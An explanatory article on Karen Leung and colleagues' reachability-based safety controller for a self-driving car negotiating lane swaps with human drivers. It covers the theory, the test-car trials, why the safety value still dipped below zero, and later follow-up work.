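# Karen Leung and co-authors on reachability-based safety for autonomous cars that interact with human drivers

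## The problem and the ideas the paper builds on

Reachability-based safety assurance is a way to keep a self-driving car out of collisions by computing in advance every situation from which another driver could force a crash. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, built this analysis into the fast controller of a full-size test car. The controller follows the path chosen by the car's planning software and departs from it only as far as needed to guard against the worst the other driver could do. In trials, the car was nearly as safe as one that abandons its plan and takes the most evasive action available, and nearly as gentle as one with no safety layer. However, it still briefly entered states from which the other driver could, in theory, force a collision.

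The authors are Karen Leung, Edward Schmerling, Mengxuan Zhang, Mo Chen, John Talbot, J. Christian Gerdes and Marco Pavone. All were at Stanford University except Chen, who had moved from a postdoc there to Simon Fraser University in Canada. Leung is now an assistant professor at the University of Washington and, according to Leung's faculty page, works part-time at NVIDIA Research.

Leung, Schmerling and colleagues first presented the idea in a shorter paper for the 2018 International Symposium on Experimental Robotics (ISER), *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*. The longer version, published in The International Journal of Robotics Research in 2020, added a way to handle static obstacles such as a road wall, a fuller account of the vehicle models and their assumptions, and a measurement of how much ensuring safety reduces the smoothness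 of the driving. It also included more experiments, including trials with a wall and a comparison with a simpler method of avoiding the other car.

### Planner and controller

Software for a mobile robot usually has layers. In this car, the upper layer is the interaction planner, which looks far ahead and chooses the desired path about three times a second. It uses a simplified model of how cars move and a learned, probabilistic model of the human driver. Below it, the tracking controller turns the path into steering and wheel-force commands 100 times a second. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that at each step it optimises a short sequence of future commands, sends the first one to the car and starts again. Its model of the car is much more accurate than the planner's and includes tyre grip, but controllers of this kind usually take little account of the car's surroundings.

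Neither the planner nor the tracking controller is well suited to collision avoidance. At a highway speed of 28 m/s, a car travels about 9 m between planner updates, and a driver in the next lane can begin to swerve in that time. The tracking controller can respond quickly enough, but its horizon is so short that a crash may already be unavoidable by the time it falls within it.

Leung and colleagues give three reasons why even a good model of human behaviour does not guarantee safety. A probabilistic planner weighs the risk of a collision against its other goals, so safety is never a hard constraint. Its model of the human may miss rare but dangerous actions. The model also takes so much computation that the planner cannot replan in time when a driver does something wildly unexpected.

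### The learned planner

The planner that the team used shows all three weaknesses. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* for traffic weaving, in which two cars side by side must swap lanes within a short time and distance, as they do where a highway on-ramp and off-ramp share a stretch of road. Who goes first isn't settled in advance, so each driver has to guess what the other intends and sometimes has to be a little assertive, and a mistake can cause a crash. For these reasons, Leung and colleagues kept the task for testing their safety controller.

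The data came from 1,105 trials in a driving simulator, in which 19 pairs of people had to swap lanes within 135 m of straight road without talking. The cars started at around 29 m/s (65 mph), with speeds and positions chosen so that either might reasonably go first. When both cars started at the same speed, the one in the left lane ended up in front 38% of the time. When the left car was 2 m/s faster, it went first in 86% of trials if it was due to draw level within a second, but in only 67% if it needed three seconds.

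A forecast that averaged these outcomes would describe a car that neither passes nor yields, which is no use to anyone. Schmerling and colleagues instead trained a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a neural network that learns a probability distribution over several distinct outcomes. Its input, x, is the history of the encounter together with a candidate plan for the robot car over the next 1.5 seconds. Its output, y, is the human's sequence of actions over the same 1.5 seconds. Between them sits a hidden variable z with a limited number of possible values, and the forecast is a weighted sum over those values:

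p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

During training, the values of z came to represent recognisably different responses, such as speeding up or slowing down. For each value, a second part of the network generates the human's actions a tenth of a second at a time, each depending on the ones before it. The model can therefore represent a driver who is sure to brake but may do it now or half a second from now. Since the robot's plan is part of the input, different plans produce different forecasts. In one example, the human would probably accelerate and pass if the robot braked, and drop back if it accelerated hard.

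The planner then chooses a path by brute force. It divides the 1.5 seconds into five windows of 0.3 seconds, and in each window the robot has eight options, combining one of four accelerations with one of two lanes. The first window is already under way while the computer works, so the planner only chooses actions for the other four, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences. It samples 16 possible human responses to each sequence and averages the cost, then scores the best 32 sequences again with 1,024 responses each and picks the one with the lowest average cost. That is about 98,000 simulated responses in roughly a quarter of a second on one graphics card. When real people drove the other simulated car, the robot would edge towards the lane divider, predicting that the human would yield. In one trial, when the human kept accelerating, the robot braked and let the human through.

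In this calculation, safety is only one penalty among several. The planner incurs a large penalty when the centres of the two cars come within 8 m of each other lengthwise and 2 m sideways, but it also incurs penalties for accelerating or braking hard and for each metre between the car and its target lane. With the published weights, over the last 75 m of road, a 1% chance of being exactly abreast with the centres 1.9 m apart, about the width of a car, adds as much expected penalty at that instant as being 15 cm further from the target lane. A heavier weight on proximity would make the planner accept less risk, but with any finite weight, the other penalties can still outweigh a small enough chance of coming too close.

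The data are also thin on the reckless driving that a safety system has to handle, because the simulator sounded an alert above 38 m/s to discourage what the team called "video game" driving. The alert makes sense for learning how people normally behave. Schmerling and colleagues described the robot as "essentially blind to what it has not seen in the data" and named a link to lower-level emergency collision avoidance as an important next step. The safety controller provides that link, and Leung's doctoral thesis, *On using formal methods for safe and robust robot autonomy* (2021), presents the prediction model and the controller as two halves of one approach.

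Leung and colleagues changed one thing in the planner. The original version scored each candidate sequence as a fixed plan, as if the robot would carry on with it however the human responded. The new version uses hindsight optimisation, a technique that Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) had applied to planning under uncertainty in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*. The planner samples many possible futures, finds the best plan for each as though that future were known, and picks the next action that does best on average. Leung and colleagues wanted the robot to take more actions that seek information, such as a small nudge that reveals whether the other driver means to yield. The technique is somewhat optimistic, since no driver knows the future before acting, and Yoon and colleagues include examples where it goes wrong.

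The safety method does not depend on these details and works with any planner that outputs a desired path. Leung and colleagues suggest that the same arrangement could work for a robot arm beside a worker or a wheeled robot on a crowded sidewalk.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

Considering everything a driver is physically able to do, however unlikely, can protect against a driver whom the model has failed to predict. Reachability analysis studies which states a system can get into. It can run forward or backward in time, and the direction greatly affects how conservative the car's driving must be.

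Suppose two cars are side by side at the same speed, the robot in the right lane and the human in the left, and each needs to move into the other's lane. The forward reachable set of the human's car contains all the states it could be in after a given time. If the car can accelerate at 4 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², the limits that Schmerling and colleagues gave their robot, then after 1.5 seconds it could be anywhere along a stretch of about 11 m. After 3 seconds the stretch is 45 m long and covers both lanes, because the human has had time to change lanes. A robot with the same limits cannot reach anywhere in those 3 seconds that the human could not also have reached, so requiring its plan to stay clear of the whole set would rule out every plan.

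Engineers usually deal with this by looking only a short way ahead and recomputing often, and Leung and colleagues acknowledge that this has worked for finding collision-free paths. But it works poorly for traffic weaving. A driver who wants a gap signals this by moving slightly towards it, which is also towards the area the forward set rules out. So the car stays back and waits for a gap that the other driver has no reason to open. The method also relies on the planner for safety, and the planner has to find a path around the set and may still be too slow for a split-second threat.

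The problem is that this treats the robot's path as fixed, when the robot can in fact see where the human goes and respond. The backward reachable set accounts for those responses. It contains every state from which a worst-case opponent can force a collision whatever the robot does, and it is computed by working back in time from the collision. With the same two cars, if the human swerves right, the robot can swerve right too, so driving side by side is acceptable, and so is edging over, as long as an escape remains open. Only a region close around the cars is off limits, and it stays fairly small even over a long time horizon, provided the human's car is no more capable than the robot's.

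When the cars run abreast at similar speeds, that region is shaped like a pear, because a car can swing its front out of the way faster than its rear. If the robot car is faster, it is unsafe close behind the human, who might brake abruptly. If the human is faster, the robot is unsafe in front, because it may be unable to get clear before the human catches up.

These calculations take a lot of computation, but a computer can do them before the drive and store the results in a table. The car then looks up its situation in the table many times a second, so it doesn't have to wait for the planner, which replans more slowly.

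### The switching controller

Robotics researchers had already used backward reachable sets, mostly through a switching controller, which lets the robot do anything until it nears the set, then drops the plan and applies the single most evasive command. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used the idea on a quadrotor drone that was learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The safety law overrode the learning program only at critical states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, reports that a drone protected in this way did not crash during its trial-and-error learning. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, extended reachability-based safety to vehicles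 in unmapped surroundings and showed that it worked with several planners and sensors, although their guarantees hold only where nothing else moves.

Researchers call such control laws "least-restrictive", which fairly describes when they intervene but not how strongly. For a drone about to hit the ground, this hardly matters, since pulling away as strongly as possible is probably what everyone wants. In traffic weaving, the cars are close together for much of the manoeuvre, so the controller is liable to discard the planner's goals in the middle of the negotiation. The car then brakes heavily or swerves, and whatever it was trying to signal to the other driver is lost. Leung and colleagues accept that the controller must sometimes discard the plan, but they object to it doing so every time it intervenes.

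Their alternative is based on the observation that more than one command is often safe near danger. The most evasive command widens the safety margin as fast as possible, but a milder one may be enough to stop the margin from shrinking. The MPC+HJI controller (HJI stands for Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs, the equation behind the backward set) therefore lets the tracking controller use any control that preserves safety, and the tracking controller picks the one that keeps the car closest to its planned path.

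Leung and colleagues adapted a tracking controller that Matthew Brown, Gerdes and two colleagues published in 2017. It used constraints of this general sort to keep a car away from obstacles, but those obstacles were stationary. Avoiding a car driven by a person requires a constraint that holds whatever the driver does next.

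## How the safety constraint works and what it guarantees

Leung and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which the robot car tries to avoid a collision and the human driver tries to cause one. Few drivers want a crash, but a robot that can avoid a driver doing everything possible to hit it can also avoid one who is careless or distracted.

The state of the game, x, describes where the cars are relative to each other and how they are moving. The robot's command, u_R, consists of a steering angle and a force at the wheels. The human's command, u_H, consists of a turning rate and an acceleration. The function f(x, u_R, u_H) gives the rate at which the state changes under both commands. The function ℓ(x) gives the distance between the rectangles that enclose the two cars and is negative when the rectangles overlap.

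### The value function

The value function V gives each state a number, which is the closest the cars will come if both players play perfectly from there:

V(x) = min_{u_H} max_{u_R} min_{s ≥ 0} ℓ(x(s))

The innermost term is the smallest separation at any later time s, which the robot tries to maximize and the human tries to minimize. If V is 0.5 m, the human cannot get closer than half a metre to a robot that evades perfectly. If V is −0.3 m, a human who attacks perfectly could make the cars overlap by 0.3 m.

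The backward reachable set contains every state where V is zero or less. A crash isn't certain inside the set, since the human may not act in the worst possible way. Weekly and Bayen (2026) explain in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* that the robot always has some command that keeps it safe when it is outside the set. On the boundary, it must use such a command immediately.

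Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, set out the rules of play for games of this kind. The opponent can react to the robot's current command but cannot foresee later ones. They also give the equation that V satisfies. Once V has settled to its long-run values, the equation is:

0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), max_{u_R} min_{u_H} ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H) }

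The gradient ∇V lists how steeply V changes with each part of the state, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the cars move. To solve the equation, a computer starts with V equal to ℓ and works backwards in time. At each point on a grid of states, it finds the robot's best command and the human's worst command for the next small time step, and it lowers V wherever the human can force the cars closer together. It stops when the values of V stop changing.

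The first part of the equation means that V can never be greater than the present separation. The second part means that when V is less than the present separation, so that the closest approach is still to come, V stays constant if both sides play perfectly.

### From one safe command to many

The switching controller's most evasive command is the one that does most to raise V when the human does the worst:

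u_R* = argmax_{u_R} min_{u_H} ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H)

The MPC+HJI controller can use any command in the safety-preserving set:

U_R(x) = { u_R : min_{u_H} ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H) ≥ 0 }

It takes only one step to show that this is enough. If the robot's command is in the set, then for any command the human chooses:

dV/dt = ∇V · f(x, u_R, u_H) ≥ min_{u_H} ∇V · f(x, u_R, u_H) ≥ 0

V changes continuously, so to go from positive to negative it would have to fall through the last few centimetres above zero. The constraint prevents V from falling in that range.

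If the fastest possible rise in V is greater than zero, the set also contains commands milder than the most evasive one.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the constraint differs from a switching controller. Let s be steering, from −1 (fully towards the other car) to 1 (fully away), and let b be braking, from −1 (full acceleration) to 1 (full braking). Suppose that, against the human's worst command, V changes at 0.8s + 0.6b − 0.5 metres per second. The robot's command is then safe if 0.8s + 0.6b is at least 0.5. Suppose the planner's preferred command is (0, 0), which means driving straight at a steady speed. V could then fall at 0.5 metres per second, which would use up a 5 cm margin in 0.1 seconds. The nearest safe command is (0.4, 0.3), a moderate swerve with some braking, which holds V steady against the human's worst command. A switching controller would instead apply full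 steering and full braking, (1, 1), and V would rise at 0.9 metres per second.

The nearest safe command also depends on the planner's command. If the planner's command is full steering towards the other car, (−1, 0), the nearest safe command is (0.04, 0.78). The car then goes almost straight and brakes hard, which at least avoids the swerve that the planner's command was meant to prevent.

Leung and colleagues say that the set of safe commands "often contains more than just the optimal avoidance control", but the exact equation allows this only in some states. As Choi and colleagues explain, several commands may qualify where V equals the present separation. Where V is lower, the robot can at best hold V steady against a perfect attacker, so only commands that tie for the maximum qualify. In the toy example, this is like raising the requirement from 0.5 to 1.4, which leaves only (1, 1) safe,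 so the two controllers do the same thing. Several commands can still tie, for instance if braking makes no difference to the worst outcome. The car also uses an approximate V, which does not satisfy the equation exactly, so the computed constraint may be looser or tighter than the true one.

Some independent evidence supports choosing the safe command nearest to the planned one, rather than switching to the most evasive command. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods by simulating a blimp flying between spherical obstacles. Choosing the nearest safe command took less control effort, and the commands changed less abruptly. However, it took more computing time because the program had to solve an optimisation problem whenever safety was at risk.

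### Why the constraint is not always on

If the constraint always applied, V could never fall, and the robot often could not move closer to the other car even when there was plenty of room. This would make traffic weaving very difficult. In theory, the robot can safely take any action while V is above zero, because it can still escape later. Leung and colleagues therefore apply the constraint only when V is at or below a safety buffer, ε, of 0.05 m.

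This still makes the constraint appear suddenly. Choi and colleagues proposed a smoother rule that lets V fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Borquez and colleagues use a version that can be applied to an existing table of V:

min_{u_H} ∇V · f ≥ −γV

With γ at 4 per second, one of the values they tried, V can fall at up to 2 m/s when it is 0.5 m, at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.05 m, and not at all when it is zero. In their blimp simulation, this gradual limit kept the vehicle clear of the obstacles throughout. With both methods that waited until the boundary to intervene, the vehicle clipped the obstacles slightly. They recommend the gradual rule with a high γ, because a low γ makes the vehicle so cautious that it takes long detours.

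### What the controller does 100 times a second

In each cycle, the controller takes the positions and motion of the two cars and looks up V and its gradient in the stored table, interpolating between grid points. If V is above 0.05 m, the controller tracks the planner's path without the safety constraint. Otherwise, it adds the constraint.

To do this quickly, it has to simplify the constraint. The controller solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, which a computer can solve within a hundredth of a second. But the car does not respond linearly to steering and wheel force, partly because its tyres can lose grip. The controller therefore finds the human's worst command and replaces the true constraint with a straight-line approximation around the robot's current command:

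M · u_R + b ≥ 0

The safety constraint allows every combination of steering and wheel force on one side of a line, as in the toy example. The human's command can be found first because the two players' commands affect separate parts of the state, so the human's worst choice is the same whatever the robot does at that instant.

The approximation may allow some commands that the exact constraint would rule out. Leung and colleagues argue that the error is small because the commands can change only a little in each step. The steering limit is 0.344 radians per second, or about 0.2° in a hundredth of a second.

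The quadratic program then plans about two seconds of driving, in five steps of 0.01 seconds followed by ten of 0.2 seconds. Its objective includes the squared errors in the car's heading and in its position along and across the path, and penalties for changing the steering or wheel force quickly. The plan must also stay within the car's physical limits and keep it from skidding. The toy example is simpler because it looks only for the single command closest to a requested one.

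The safety constraint applies to the first three steps, or 30 milliseconds. In theory, it only needs to apply to the next command, but Leung and colleagues extended it to allow for the approximations. Programs of this kind normally refine their linear approximations and solve the problem several times before acting. This one solves it once per cycle because the problem hardly changes in a hundredth of a second.

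### The car models and the cost of the table

The models used to compute the table have to be accurate enough to be useful but simple enough to make the computation feasible. For the robot, Leung and colleagues use a single-track or "bicycle" model, which merges the left and right wheels. It has six states: two for position and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. It also accounts for how hard braking reduces the grip available for steering. The human's car has a simpler model with four states: two for position and one each for heading and speed.

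That makes ten states in all, but only the relative position and heading of the cars matter, which brings the total down to seven:

- how far the human is ahead of or behind the robot
- how far the human is to one side
- the difference in heading
- the robot's forward speed
- the robot's sideways speed
- the robot's turning rate
- the human's speed

The grid has 13 points for each of the two position states and 9 for each of the other five, or about 10 million combinations (13 × 13 × 9⁵). The computation took about 70 hours on an eight-core desktop processor. The 2018 version, which used simpler equations for the robot's motion, reports 16 hours for the same grid on a slightly faster processor.

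The table is large but coarse. It covers 15 m ahead of and behind the robot and 5 m to each side. Neighbouring points are 2.5 m apart lengthwise and 0.83 m apart sideways, and neighbouring headings differ by 22.5°. The speeds run from 1 to 12 m/s, well short of the 28 m/s in the original highway task, so the table would have to be recomputed for that task.

Each state added to the model with 9 grid points makes the grid nine times larger. If computing time grew in proportion, an eighth state would lengthen the 70-hour calculation to about 26 days, and a ninth to nearly eight months. In *OptimizedDP*, a paper on a software library for these calculations, Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) put the practical limit at about six dimensions on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. Leung and colleagues used seven dimensions by accepting a coarse grid.

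Computers have since become much faster, but the amount of computation still grows with each added dimension. Weekly and Bayen solved a four-dimensional problem with 6.8 million grid points in 0.22 seconds on one workstation graphics card. They could solve a coarser version, with about 920,000 points, within 16 milliseconds. This might allow a car to update its table while driving, for example if the road became slippery. However, they still regard four dimensions as the limit for real-time use, and fully recalculating the seven-dimensional table is well beyond that.

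### What the guarantee requires

The theory guarantees that no action by the human can cause a collision if the robot starts outside the backward reachable set and always obeys the exact constraint when required. This guarantee holds only under certain conditions.

The most demanding condition is that the model must be correct. Leung and colleagues computed the table as if the robot could instantly set its steering to any angle up to 18° each way. The real car takes about two seconds to go from one limit to the other, so V can overstate the robot's ability to escape. They consider this the main reason V fell below zero in the trials. The model also lets the human's car change how sharply it turns in an instant, which a real car cannot do, but this error makes the robot more cautious than necessary.

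The human's car must also be no more capable than the robot's in the long run. Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same power, steering and friction limits. Without this condition, a faster attacker might eventually catch the robot from almost anywhere, and the backward reachable set could keep growing as the time horizon lengthened. Engineers could instead compute the set for a fixed number of seconds, but the guarantee would last only that long. On a real road, the human's car may be more capable than the robot's.

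The theory also requires the robot to know the state of both cars exactly, but real sensors always have some error. It covers only one other car, though Leung and colleagues suggest handling several by calculating V separately for each and using the lowest value. This keeps the computation manageable but loses the guarantee, because the best way to escape one car may lead into the path of another. Walls raise the same difficulty, because the table for two cars doesn't rule out swerving off the road.

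Even if all these conditions held, the software would only approximate the theory. The safety buffer is only 5 cm, while the grid cells are 2.5 m long and 0.83 m wide, so errors in the table could easily exceed the buffer. V also has no single gradient at some points, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. The proof assumes that the controller can respond continuously, but it acts at intervals. Borquez and colleagues attribute the small collisions in their blimp simulation to the grid and the time step, even though their grid was much finer and had only four dimensions.

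The controller can break the safety constraint. The limit on steering speed may leave no command that satisfies it, and the program must still send a command to the car. Leung and colleagues therefore include a slack variable, which lets the program violate the constraint in return for a heavy penalty, although the theory requires a hard limit. With the published weights, allowing V to fall at 0.1 m/s for all three steps adds about the same penalty as being 0.86 m to one side of the path for the full two seconds. The program is therefore unlikely to violate the constraint that much for 30 milliseconds of better tracking.

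## What the car trials and simulations showed

Applying the theory to a car required many approximations, so Leung and colleagues needed to test the controller on a real car to see how much of the protection remained. They used X1, an experimental car from Stanford's Dynamic Design Lab, at Thunderhill Raceway Park. X1 weighs nearly two tonnes, and a computer can operate its steering, motor and brakes. Satellite and inertial sensors track its position to within a few centimetres, 100 times a second. An ordinary desktop PC on board ran both the planner and the controller.

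### The human car

X1 did not share the track with another full-size car in any trial. In the first set of trials, the human-driven car was simulated. A person drove it with a joystick, and X1's computer received its exact position and speed. In the second set, a person drove a radio-controlled car a tenth the size of a real one, fitted with a mast that X1's three LiDARs (laser scanners) could detect. X1 estimated the small car's position, velocity and acceleration from the scans with a Kalman filter, a standard way of combining noisy measurements with a prediction of movement.

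Both sets of car trials were much slower than the highway task, which ran at 28 m/s. The trials with the virtual car averaged about 8 m/s. To reach that speed, the team shortened the track, subtracted a constant from the forward speeds and stretched time by a third, which cut the accelerations to 9/16 of their highway values. The trials with the small car averaged 4 m/s, about as fast as the car could go with its mast in the crosswinds.

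In both sets, the person driving the human car was free to be careless and swerve blindly towards X1.

### How the controllers responded

Leung and colleagues compared three controllers: the MPC tracking controller alone, the switching controller and MPC+HJI. They illustrated the differences with two encounters in which the virtual car cut into X1's path. X1 used MPC+HJI in one and the switching controller in the other. They then simulated what all three controllers would have done from the moment V first dropped below the 0.05 m buffer. The simulations kept the planned path fixed, but the real car's planner kept revising it.

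MPC alone did not react and kept following the planned path, and V did not recover. The switching controller raised V as fast as it could and took the car far outside its lane. MPC+HJI also swerved and braked, but less, and mostly stopped V from falling further.

Even so, in some trials in which X1 was travelling faster, MPC+HJI made the car swerve smoothly but so far that it left its lane completely. This is harmless on an empty test track, but on a real road a wall or another car could be in the way.

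In the trials with the small radio-controlled car, X1 behaved much the same way. In the example Leung and colleagues show, the small car nudges towards X1, which swerves gently away. The results, which they call preliminary, suggest that the controller can work with imperfect measurements, but don't show how large an error it can tolerate.

### Measuring safety and efficiency

To compare the controllers over several X1 trials, the team defined two measures of safety and two of efficiency. Total safety adds up V over the time it spends at or below zero:

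S_total = ∫₀ᵀ 1[V(x(t)) ≤ 0] · V(x(t)) dt

Here T is the length of the encounter, and the term 1[…] equals one when V is at or below zero and zero otherwise. A perfect score is therefore zero. If V stayed at −0.3 m for 0.2 seconds, total safety would be −0.06 metre-seconds. Worst-case safety is simply the lowest value V reaches:

S_worst = min_t V(x(t))

The efficiency measures use the car's forward and sideways accelerations, a_x and a_y, as a stand-in for passenger comfort and control effort. Average efficiency is:

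E_avg = 1 − (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ √(a_x² + a_y²)/g dt

A car at constant velocity scores 1. A car that brakes at half a g for one second of an otherwise steady ten-second drive scores 0.95. Worst-case efficiency considers only the most violent moment, so the same car should score 0.5. However, the paper prints the formula with a maximum:

E_worst = max_t (1 − √(a_x² + a_y²)/g)

The printed formula takes a maximum, which would pick out the gentlest moment and give the car a score of 1. Leung and colleagues describe the measure as the largest g-force experienced, so the formula should take a minimum, and the maximum is probably a misprint.

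MPC+HJI was almost as safe as the switching controller and almost as efficient as MPC alone, on both the average and the worst-case measures. The switching controller was the safest, but its heavy braking and sharp swerves made it less efficient. MPC alone had lower safety scores, and they varied more because they depended on what the human did.

These results from the real car are the paper's main evidence that the method gives most of the safety with little loss of comfort. But Leung and colleagues only plot them, without tabulating the values or stating how many trials they ran, so it is hard to say how reliable the small differences are.

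The efficiency measure also reflects how smoothly the car drives but not whether it completes the lane change, so a car that drifted along gently and never changed lanes would score very well. Leung and colleagues mention the time taken to complete the manoeuvre as an alternative measure, but they don't report it. The safety scores come from the same table of V that the two safety controllers use, so if the table is wrong about which states are dangerous, the scores are wrong too.

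### Why V fell below zero

The table was wrong in an important way. If the theory had applied exactly, V would never have fallen below zero with either safety controller, but Leung and colleagues report that it did "in all cases", on the car and in simulation. In one encounter, V fell from about 0.5 m, its value when the cars start side by side at 8 m/s, to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second.

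This means that a perfect attacker could have made the cars overlap by 30 cm. The people driving the human car were careless but not perfect attackers, and X1 avoided a collision. Still, for a short time its safety depended on what the human did next, which the method is meant to prevent. Leung's thesis describes the work as "demonstrating clear connections between theory and practice". That fairly describes how the car behaved, but the safety guarantee did not carry over to practice.

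Leung and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the steering, which the table treats as instant. X1's steering has 36° of travel in all, or 0.628 radians. At its limit of 0.344 radians per second, going from one end to the other takes:

0.628 / 0.344 ≈ 1.8 seconds

Going from straight ahead to full steering takes about 0.9 seconds, half the time needed to steer from one end to the other. In the 2018 version, Leung and colleagues gave the end-to-end time as about one second. The table also assumes that the wheel force can change instantly. In a state that the table rates as barely safe, the escape may depend on immediate full steering, but the real car can turn its wheels only about 6° in 0.3 seconds.

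The tracking controller respects the steering limit, so if the constraint switches on too late for any command to satisfy it, V keeps dropping until the wheels have turned far enough.

The low speed of the trials may have made the steering delay matter more. By a rough calculation from X1's published dimensions and tyre stiffness, a steady turn at half a g needs about 13° of steering at 8 m/s, which takes two-thirds of a second to reach, but only about 1.5° at 28 m/s, which takes less than a tenth of a second. Steering delay might therefore matter less at highway speed, though nobody tested the controller that fast. The car's body would still take time to respond, and everything else would happen faster.

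Leung and colleagues first conclude that the table is too optimistic about the robot and too cautious about the human. It also treats the human's steering as instant. As a result, the car can both be slow to escape a real threat and react to a nearby driver who poses none.

### Why a larger buffer does not solve it

An obvious remedy is to make the safety buffer, ε, larger so that the constraint switches on earlier. If V fell steadily from 0.5 m to −0.3 m over 0.3 seconds, it would cross the 5 cm buffer in about 0.02 seconds, during which the steering can turn only 0.4°.

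Leung and colleagues estimate that a buffer above 0.5 m might give the steering enough time. But V is also 0.5 m when the cars start side by side. With a buffer that large, the constraint would be active from the start, and the controller would push the car out of its lane to keep its distance. The car then couldn't complete the lane swap, even beside a considerate driver.

The existing buffer is already large enough to cause some unnecessary swerving. In simulation, the human's car could make the robot swerve just by staying in its own lane, slightly towards the robot's side. No single value of ε fixes both problems, because the buffer depends only on V, not on whether the wheels are already pointing the right way.

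Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, criticises hand-tuned buffers of this kind as ad hoc and sometimes needlessly cautious. The paper's method calculates which states could reach the unsafe set before the controller's next update, under the worst possible robot control and disturbance, and switches to the evasive command in those states. In simulations of a small robot driving among round obstacles, this raised the number of safe runs out of 100 from 11 to 67 with ten updates a second, and from 6 to 86 with an update every 0.4 seconds. Some runs still failed, even with a perfect model and perfect measurements, because the unsafe set was calculated as if control were continuous.

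This calculation deals with the wait for the next update, which is 0.01 seconds on X1. At the rate of fall in the example above, V would fall by less than 3 cm in that time, so the 5 cm buffer would be enough. The steering delay is up to 90 times longer. A gradual limit on how fast V may fall would make the car start turning its wheels sooner without freezing V, but Leung and colleagues did not try one.

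### Putting the steering into the model

The more direct remedy is to add the steering angle to the state, so that the table accounts for where the wheels point and how fast that can change. Leung and colleagues recommend this, along with a similar change to the human's turning rate. The state would then have eight or nine variables instead of seven, which they thought might be too many to compute the table even before the drive.

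Six years later, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, including Talbot from the original paper, made the change to the robot's side of the model in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026). They used eight states, including the steering angle and the wheel force, and treated the rates of change of these two as the commands. They avoided the enormous grid by training a neural network to approximate V. Their full-size electric car had much the same steering delay as X1, since its limits also imply about 1.8 seconds to steer from one end to the other.

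A professional driver then tried to drive the car out of a marked corridor on a test track, at up to 20.8 m/s. The safety filter kept the car's centre of gravity inside the corridor in every session. It changed the driver's command 84% of the time, and near the boundary it often steered in the opposite direction.

This is good evidence that a reachability controller can cope with slow steering on a real car. It is weaker evidence about traffic weaving, because the corridor's edges did not move and the trials had no second car. The network's V is also an approximation, and Sahin and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. Other errors in the model can still be serious. In their simulations at the grip they had measured for the test surface, a filter that overestimated the friction coefficient by 0.20 let the car leave the corridor in 43% of runs.

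### Avoiding a wall

Because of the large swerves off the road, Leung and colleagues added a virtual wall along the road's edge. They compared two ways of avoiding the wall, using only simulations, which they say matched the car's behavior relatively well. One method limits how far the car may stray sideways from its planned path at every step of the tracking controller's two-second plan. The other uses a second reachability table, for the car and the wall, and adds another safety constraint when the value in that table drops to 0.05 m. This table needs only five states, because the wall doesn't move and the car's position along it doesn't matter, and it took about 40 minutes to compute.

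In each simulation, the human's car stayed in the left lane. The team deliberately started the robot in the right lane inside the backward reachable set, so that it would swerve right as soon as it began to plan for itself. The methods then produced very different driving:

- With the path limits, the car swerved, steered smoothly back onto the road and avoided the wall.
- With the reachability constraint, it took no account of the wall until the last moment, then braked almost to a stop and eventually turned the steering to its limit.
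- With no protection from the wall, it swerved completely off the road. It then rushed to reach the left lane before the road ended, overshot, and left the road on the other side.

The path limits work better because the controller can account for the wall early and spread the correction over the whole two-second plan, which covers about 16 m at 8 m/s. The reachability constraint applies to only the next 30 milliseconds, and the theory behind it assumes that the car can and will take extreme action at the last moment. Leung and colleagues therefore recommend path limits for static obstacles and reachability constraints for things whose movements are uncertain.

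The path limits protect the car only as far ahead as the plan extends. The comparison tests only one kind of reachability constraint, which switches on abruptly and assumes instant steering. Sahin and colleagues also used reachability to keep a car within fixed boundaries. They included the steering delay in the model and used a gradual limit on V, and their car could still race around the track. They did not compare this with path limits, but the result suggests that the near stop was partly due to how late the constraint switched on.

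### Predicting a single path for the human

Path limits work well for walls and might also replace the reachability constraint for cars, but the controller would then need a prediction of where the other car will be. Leung and colleagues simulated a simple version in which the controller predicts, at every update, that the human will continue at the current speed and heading.

The human's car instead curved into the robot's lane. A car travelling at 8 m/s and pointing 5° towards the next lane will move about 0.7 m sideways in a second if it goes straight. If it also turns at a modest 10° per second, it will move about 1.4 m. The controller corrects its forecast at every update, but each new forecast still underestimates how far the car will move sideways. In the simulation, the limits were too loose in the middle of the lane change. By the time they tightened, the robot could no longer escape,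 and the cars collided.

In the same situation, MPC+HJI with path limits for the wall avoided both the human and the wall. Leung and colleagues say it also stayed outside the backward reachable set, but this is hard to reconcile with their statement that V fell below zero in all cases.

The simulation shows why relying on a single forecast is dangerous, but it is only one example, and the simple method was bound to predict the human's path badly. Leung and colleagues note that the controller could instead take its forecast from the planner's learned model of the driver. They did not test this stronger alternative, though doing so would better show how much the worst-case analysis adds.

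### When a collision cannot be ruled out

In these trials, the robot usually had room to move out of the way. With a wall on one side and several cars around it, it may have no command that guarantees safety. Leung and colleagues accept that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may be unrealistic and propose changing what V measures.

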